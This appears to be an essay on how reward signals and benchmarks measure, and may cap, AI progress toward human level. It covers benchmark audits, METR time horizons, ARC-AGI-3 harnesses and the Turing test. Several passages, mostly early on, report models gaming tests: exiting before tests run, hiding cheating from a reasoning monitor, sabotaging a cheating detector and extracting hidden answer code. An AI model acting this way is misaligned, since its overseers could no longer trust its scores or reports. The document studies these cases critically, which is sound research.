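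These tasks can't be passed without cheating, so the rates don't show how often models cheat on ordinary work. The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. On a set of shorter programming tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from over 85% to 1%. Giving the model a way to stop and report the conflict reduced the 54% rate to 9%.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that training can produce this behaviour. While they were training a reasoning model on programming tasks, it learned to make the program exit before the tests ran, which the checker recorded as a pass. A second model caught many such cases by reading the first model's reasoning. But when the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

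A later experiment at Anthropic suggests that the habit of gaming tests can spread to other behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model documents describing ways to game tests, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had actually used and that were open to those tricks. The model learned the tricks, and when later asked to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. The documents made the tricks easier to find than usual, but a model that weakens its own checker could make scores on other tasks unreliable too. Wang and colleagues treat tampering with tests, logs and tools as the last stage of reward hacking, which becomes possible once an agent can act on the system that grades it. In August 2026 METR reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company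 Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

A failure like this lowers the ceiling only until developers fix the flaw that allowed it. They can make the test files read-only, run hidden tests that the model never sees, or check the code on a separate machine, as Epoch AI does with its proofs. Each fix makes honest work more rewarding relative to cheating. For large programs, though, nobody can write tests for every requirement.

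### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton want to go further and reward agents for what happens in the world. Their list of usable signals includes error rates, energy consumption, crop yields and health measurements, but also profit, likes and exam results. Likes are similar to the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training before the model began to flatter its users, and exam results were Campbell's own example of a measure that loses its value once it becomes the goal. Rewarding measured consequences avoids the errors people make when they judge a plan in advance, but the consequence measured can still be the wrong one to reward.

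Silver and Sutton accept that no single signal will do for an assistant that must serve many aims. They suggest a neural network that combines signals according to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would correct the combination over time. The system would therefore still ultimately depend on human approval, though people would be judging results they had experienced.

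Results can also arrive too late to train on, as when a bridge's faults take years to appear. Silver and Sutton suggest using simulators in some such cases, for example to measure the strength of a new material. But a simulator is accurate only about the effects its makers included.

### Work that has no checker

The request to explain why a bridge is unsafe has no answer key and no quick consequence. For work like this, developers increasingly write down criteria and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. The reward is usually a weighted share of the criteria met:

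$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where c_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the criterion's weight. For the bridge, an engineer might give 5 points for naming the missing brace, 3 for saying how the deck would fail without it, and 1 for plain language. The friendly explanation that blames the handrail scores 1/9, or 0.11. The dry one that only names the brace scores 5/9, or 0.56. A rater who would have been charmed by the friendly version no longer decides the matter, because the engineer's knowledge is in the criteria.

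In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared this method with asking the judging model for one overall score. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, models trained with criteria scored up to 31% higher in relative terms. Physicians wrote HealthBench's grading criteria, but a language model applies them, as in training, so the improvement could partly reflect what such judges score highly.

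An answer can meet written criteria without being good. For example, one that lists every part of the bridge as a possible fault earns the 5 points because it names the missing brace. Zenan Huang and colleagues (2025) saw something similar when they trained a model on a large collection of written criteria. The model began complimenting the question and praising its own work, which the judge rewarded, so they added a criterion penalising both habits. Written criteria allow many more tasks to be checked, but the quality of the checks is limited by the experts' foresight and the judge's ability to recognise what they asked for.

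Developers could do without such criteria if skill gained on checkable problems carried over to all other tasks. Early evidence was mixed. When OpenAI introduced o1-preview in September 2024, people preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in some language tasks such as personal writing.

In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models trained to reason, and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics didn't improve much elsewhere. The training method made a large difference. When the researchers trained the same model on mathematics alone, rewarding correct answers improved its work in other fields too, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at tasks that didn't need such reasoning.

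Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) then trained models on checkable problems from six fields to see which skills benefit. Results in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from other fields. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved only when the models trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining data contains much more text on the first three fields. If they are right, training on mathematics can help a model use what it has already read about bridges, but it won't teach the model much that the text left out.

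## How well do test scores show how near current systems are to human level?

Training on mathematics improves some kinds of work but not others, so a high score on a mathematics test is weak evidence of how well a model explains bridge faults. The score may not even measure the model's mathematical ability accurately, because benchmarks contain wrong answers, faulty tests and questions that models saw in training. Some of these faults make models look worse than they are.

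### What a benchmark measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and lists several ways to check it. For example, a benchmark meant to measure skill at finding bridge faults has content validity if it covers all the important kinds of fault and not only missing braces. It has predictive validity if models that score well on it later do well on real bridges.

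Two further checks compare benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that different tests of mathematical reasoning should give broadly similar results (convergent validity), and that the pattern of agreement should separate mathematics from other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest model of this treats each score as a mixture:

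$$x_{ij}=\lambda_j\theta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here x_ij is the score of model i on benchmark j, θ_i is the model's ability, λ_j is how strongly scores on the benchmark depend on that ability, and ε_ij covers everything else, such as trouble with the answer format. But if several benchmarks share a fault, their scores can agree for reasons other than ability. For example, when the questions from five mathematics tests have all leaked into the training data, scores on all five rise together.

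Bean and 28 other reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Any claim about human level requires comparing models with people, which 32.4% of the papers did. The reviewers left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some that developers cite most.

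One of its examples is the AIME, a school mathematics contest. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems contain numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well the model handles the awkward numbers that real beams usually have.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that "intelligence" is a stable enough idea to test for at all. They compared models' results on two generations of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, with their ratings on Chatbot Arena and their scores on three practical benchmarks. Models that did better on the puzzles were often no better on the rest. Some of that mismatch may come from Arena, since user votes have faults of their own. Dhar and colleagues would rather measure generality, which they define as average performance over a wide range of tasks:

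$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[f_M(t)\big]$$

where f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q determines how often each task comes up. The answer depends heavily on Q. Suppose a model gets 90% on beam calculations and 30% on explanations, while an engineer gets 70% on both. If nine tasks in ten are calculations, the model averages 84% and beats the engineer. If nine in ten are explanations, it averages 36%.

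Dhar and colleagues add that an average score may not show whether a model fails on the hardest tasks or on trivial ones. They therefore measure how widely a model's successes are spread across difficulty levels, and treat a narrower spread as greater generality. But by their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder scores 1.2 for generality, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 8 scores 0.15. The spread is informative only alongside the difficulty the model reaches.

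### Software tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, was once the standard benchmark for programming. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix, which is graded with hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and had three engineers review each problem.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests passed only fixes written in a particular way, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests loads a function called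 get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name fails.

Since 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, at least 16.4% of the benchmark was faulty. If no one could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score was 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so faulty tests would account for most of the gap between them and a perfect score.

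The same audit also found an error that raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned release notes that named a parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. Each could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes, so each had seen some of them in training. The audit doesn't establish whether the leaked solutions raised any one model's score by more than the faulty tests lowered it.

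OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents reviewed the tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

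A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound. It must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 by the agents' count. Some broken tasks are easy to pass. The engineers judged weak tests, which accept incomplete fixes, to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. In other tasks the description omits a requirement, and a model can pass by guessing it or by having seen the original code. We therefore can't correct the score by subtracting the broken tasks, and would need to rerun the models on the sound ones.

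### When a flaw in a test becomes a flaw in training

As with the accuracy score for bridge designs, a faulty benchmark starts to affect models' abilities when developers use it to decide which changes to keep. Bean and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly try new techniques on a popular benchmark and keep the ones that raise the score, so the surviving techniques increasingly suit that test.

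Suppose a developer can make only one of two changes to its training. The first makes the model better at repairing software, so it passes 10 more of the 418 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the audit didn't find faulty. The second makes the model better at remembering public code, so it passes 15 more of the 82 faulty problems by guessing the hidden function names. The first change adds 2 points to the score and the second adds 3. A developer who goes by the score picks the second and ends up with a model that repairs software no better than before. This can happen even if none of the test problems were in the training data.

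OpenAI says flawed evaluations can distort research priorities. If the developer in this example also tested both changes on newly written problems, the first would score higher. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items private for this reason.

### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that would each take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest set, Tier 4, had 50 problems, 48 of them private. On the private problems, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. However, network errors and timeouts affected eight of its 48 attempts, and Epoch AI usually marked such attempts wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19%, with three such failures. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%.

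OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* offers some evidence against this. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, five of which were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

FrontierMath's problems were less reliable than their reputation suggested. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. It made a much larger correction on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 42% of all FrontierMath problems had errors. In Tier 4, the company corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

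The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. That is equivalent to solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved.

The corrections could explain only part of the rise from Gemini 3 Pro's 19% to Astra's 97.6%. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine problems. If it had also solved all 12 corrected problems and the three it lost to network failures, it would have scored 24 of 41, or 59%. Even on these very generous assumptions, most of the gap between 59% and Astra's score reflects a real difference between the models on these problems.

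According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, correcting the benchmark raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. Because 19 of the 50 problems in the old Tier 4 were faulty, a perfect mathematician could have scored well below 100% on it. A benchmark can therefore be good enough to rank models but still poorly measure how close they are to human level.

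### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The third ARC-AGI benchmark puts a player into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. A player who needs many more actions than the human baseline gets less credit. This benchmark comes closer than most to testing human level in its most demanding sense, which is learning something new from little experience.

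ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored differently on the same games because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where it carried forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off. With its reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% in that harness.

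TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Under the same conditions, its successor, Astra, scored 62.7%, which is a very large improvement. Headlines often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, which was achieved under different conditions.

Sol's low score was also partly due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that ARC Prize's official software discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and, in long games, its oldest moves as well, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

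Which harness is better depends on what we want to compare. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to manage with it. But human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people.

Although ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, an ordinary person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. On that estimate, Sol scored below the average tester even with the better settings. Astra's 62.7% is above 48%, but ARC Prize measured it on a different set of games.

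ARC Prize also counted actions directly. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI systems, but now accepts that Astra has passed human parity on this measure.

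The measure counts only experience within the game, not the enormous amount of material Astra learned from beforehand. People also bring years of experience to a new game, but far less text. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR expresses ability as a length of time. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple form of such a curve is

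$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. These two values give a β of about 0.6, so the model would succeed on roughly 81% of one-hour tasks and 56% of eight-hour ones. An employer who hears "12 hours" and hands over a day and a half of work should expect failure half the time.

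Even the 12-hour estimate is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people need for them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had changed its tasks and the software for running them. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

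GPT-5.6 Sol raised a harder problem because it cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon, according to METR (2026), depends on how we count such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
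| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The spread is so wide because the result depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four tasks are left out. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for a user who wants honest work. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Running those tasks again with the loophole closed would help show whether it could.

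METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### Scores compared with work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to report how well agents handle the work of the companies' own staff. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The report defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

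A system that fits that description may still need human help. Help Net Security reported in September that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. If 60 of 100 such tasks succeeded, agents would have completed fewer than 30 unaided.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), directly estimates how often agents succeed without help. Between March and October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. It was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% on launching one, and 25% on writing code for the systems that run finished models.

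These figures come from real work, so unlike scores on a fixed benchmark, they can change when the mix of tasks changes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, and succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of systems code tasks. If monitoring grows from 40% to 60% of the tasks, overall success rises from 47% to 57% without any improvement in the model. The figures can also understate improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

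In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam compares such figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert general capability scores into METR's time horizons are 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly misrepresent what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

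Much of this gap could come from how each side measures human time. METR uses the times of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR would call three hours long might take an OpenAI researcher 18 minutes. If experts were the full ten times faster, a substantial gap of about three to four times would remain. That would fit Naam's other explanation, that benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score.

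METR has acknowledged the same bias. It examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on an index of benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR cautioned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

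### Work that depends on judgement

If easily scored tasks make current models look closer to human level than they are, models should fall furthest short on tasks where success is hardest to define. Kirgis and colleagues examined this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

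Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers who wrote a paper may also be strict when judging anyone else's answer to their question. To place the agents relative to human level, we would need to know how often the same researchers would reject the work of a capable colleague who started from the same question. But the agents probably didn't fail for lack of programming skill, since they completed the programming.

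METR's newest tests support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

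The philosophy result compares models with people on the same task, so it is better evidence of a missing skill than the evaluation result. The staff's judgment of the evaluation designs would be more informative if they had also judged designs by people, and it may have the usual weaknesses of human ratings.

Researchers at OpenAI described a similar shortfall in the company's November report, according to Infobae. Some said that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close review before anyone built on it. The researchers who handled pretraining for GPT-6 Astra said that people had come up with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. The shortfall may therefore be shrinking, though these are a few people's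 impressions of their own work.

### Why more code hasn't meant as much more software

Other gaps appear only after a model has produced its output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. These findings don't establish that most of the extra code was worthless.

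However, programmers spend only part of their time writing code. They also decide what to build, review one another's changes and talk to users. Suppose coding takes a share s of the work behind a release, AI makes it k times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

An increase of 180% in coding means k = 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, releases grow by a factor of 1.30, which matches the 30% increase that Demirer and colleagues observed. Even if coding took no time at all, releases could grow by only 56%. A human programmer who worked 2.8 times as fast would face the same limit, so this kind of gap between the growth in coding and the growth in releases doesn't show that the model is below human level at coding.

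We can't tell from the study how much of the gap has this cause. Coding activity is itself a proxy, and some of the additional code may be padding or need repair later. In METR's 2025 test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, none of the code that passed the projects' tests was ready to merge. Poor code also takes longer to review, so a model's weakness can appear in the figures as a human bottleneck. Downloads depend on other things too, such as how many people want another app.

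The same arithmetic helps explain a contrast in METR's study of Anthropic. Employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but the company's measured progress had not quite doubled. METR gave the polls very little weight, partly because people had answered with little thought and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

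Cost can also limit use. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work per day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000. A firm that can't justify such bills will get less from the same model than OpenAI does. Low use at another firm is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability unless we also know what the firm could afford and whether it had reorganised its work around the new tools.

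## Is convincing but imperfect performance enough for human-level intelligence?

Firms don't expect perfect work from their staff, so mistakes alone don't put an AI system below human level. People who reject the ceiling argument can therefore reply that a proxy only has to give better work a higher score until the model matches a competent person. Faults in the proxy that matter only beyond that point limit superhuman ability, which is a separate question.

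### How good does a proxy have to be?

Developers might train a model to find faults in bridges using an answer key that is wrong about one bridge in ten because its author never looked for corrosion. A model that matched the key perfectly would miss corrosion too, so it would find the real fault in 90% of the bridges. An engineer who does look for corrosion might find the fault in only 80%. The key would then limit the model's accuracy, but to a level above this engineer's.

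But on corroded bridges alone, the engineer finds 80% of the faults and the model finds none. The reply therefore works only for a stated range of tasks, and an average can hide a weakness that no employer would accept. The reply also depends on which person we pick for the comparison. In the best-of-n example, the model could match someone who averaged 0.82 but not someone who averaged 0.88.

A limit on a measure also needn't limit ability. A model that scores 100% on a test can still improve at the work the test was meant to represent. Developers want to sell useful systems, so when one measure stops helping, they look for another. It would be a strange coincidence if every measure they could devise stopped working just below human level.

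The coincidence is less strange for measures made from human judgement. Raters may well stop recognising better work near their own level of ability, so we should expect a limit around there, though it could be slightly above or below human level. This argument is weaker for next-token prediction, since Yudkowsky showed that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

### People learn from proxies too

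Students work for marks and apprentices work for their employer's approval, and many become competent even though neither marks nor approval is the same as competence. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander extends this comparison to the origin of the human brain.

Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced. The genome is too small to contain everything a person needs to know, such as the words of their native language, so people inherit ways of learning instead. Alexander thinks the most powerful of these is predictive coding. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts the next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. He compares AI companies to evolution, and next-token prediction to the brain's prediction of sensory input.

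Alexander argues that training leaves both humans and AIs with a model of the world, and that thinking happens in this model. A person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, even though reproduction shaped the brain that does the sum. A monk can even use that brain to choose celibacy. For AI, Alexander cites Anthropic research on how Claude predicts line breaks. Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line along spirals in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the spirals to compare them. Training produced this method without anyone designing it.

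Natural selection applies a crude measure, yet it produced human intelligence, so a crude training measure can produce more than crude abilities. But natural selection has applied the same criterion to every species, and almost none of them evolved the ability to do algebra, so we can't infer from this one success how often to expect another.

Reproductive success is also harder to fake than a rater's approval, which a model can win without doing the job. In this respect, evolution is more like the rewards from the world that Silver and Sutton recommend than like preference training. Exams are a limited comparison too, because an engineer also learns from colleagues' objections and from bridges that failed. Alexander accepts that some differences between how people and AI systems learn might be important. He argues that calling a model a next-token predictor doesn't establish that it can't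 think.

### Turing's case for judging by conversation

Perhaps a system's behaviour can settle whether it is intelligent, even if its training measure can't. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often.

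Turing argued that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human activity. Examiners already used them in oral exams to find out whether a student understood a subject or had learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The questioner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. If a machine could keep answering like this, Turing thought, most sceptics would accept the test, because otherwise they would have to doubt that other people think.

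Turing also made an early version of the "good enough" argument. Some critics pointed to mathematical proofs that any given machine must fail on certain questions. He replied that people often give wrong answers too, so they shouldn't take much pleasure in a machine's mistakes.

In one of Turing's sample answers, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a machine to make mistakes like this on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. A machine can therefore do better in the game by giving worse answers. He also accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose, so failing the test proves little. He still thought that passing it would be enough.

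### Block's objection

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that passing the Turing test is not enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, and storing the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, choosing only from conversations that match everything typed so far, until the hour ends.

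This machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He makes the same point with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. The man seems brilliant in both games, although he may not know how to play.

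Block accepts that a designed machine could be intelligent. If engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, he would credit the machine with the results. So his objection applies to language models only if they work like his list, and they can't do so in general. Even with just ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, far more than any computer could store. A model that answers sensibly in conversations nobody has had before must be using something more general than a list. Block says real intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, but he admits he can't say exactly what that is.

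Models can still behave like Block's machine on particular questions. A model that reproduces a leaked solution to a SWE-bench problem is displaying the intelligence of the programmer who wrote it. The model may fail on a similar problem whose solution never leaked, just as the chess player would not know what to play if one of the grandmasters left.

In his paper, Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, which differs from all three meanings of human level. If his machine replied sensibly to everything, a user who wanted only sensible replies would have no reason to care how it produced them.

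### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Turing forecast that in about 50 years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the experiment with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, the interrogator had a split screen with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person.

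Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system as the human.

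| System | All games | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

By Turing's standard, a machine succeeds if it fools at least 30% of interrogators. GPT-4.5 did so even without the persona. But ELIZA came within seven percentage points of it, which suggests that the standard is low. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI system.

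A perfect imitation of a person would be judged human about half the time, since the interrogator would have to guess. GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, so its persona fitted interrogators' idea of a human better than the actual humans did. Jones and Bergen chose the persona by testing five prompts and seven models on earlier players and keeping what worked best. This is a small-scale version of optimising against human judges, although the final results came from new judges.

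The persona also worked partly by hiding the model's ability. Interrogators were especially accurate when they judged someone to be human because that person didn't know something. A model that answered every question as well as it could would have done worse.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. But they reject the idea that simple tricks explain the whole result, because a model could win only by seeming more human than a real person in the same game.

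The median game had eight messages. A system that gave itself away in one reply out of 50 would get through eight replies undetected 85% of the time, but through 200 replies less than 2% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, any of which might produce a different result.

### Impressing raters without closing the gap

In a 2023 experiment, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether convincing work is also good work. They trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide variety of requests, then showed about 70 crowdworkers pairs of answers to 255 new requests, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

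Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the original 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% and ChatGPT scored 31%. Training the original model to imitate ChatGPT's answers lowered its score to 15%. The imitators did no better than the original models on programming, school mathematics or a broad test of knowledge.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before imitation training. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, it wrote an overview, a numbered list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Judging with GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers didn't help much, since its ratings followed the same trends.

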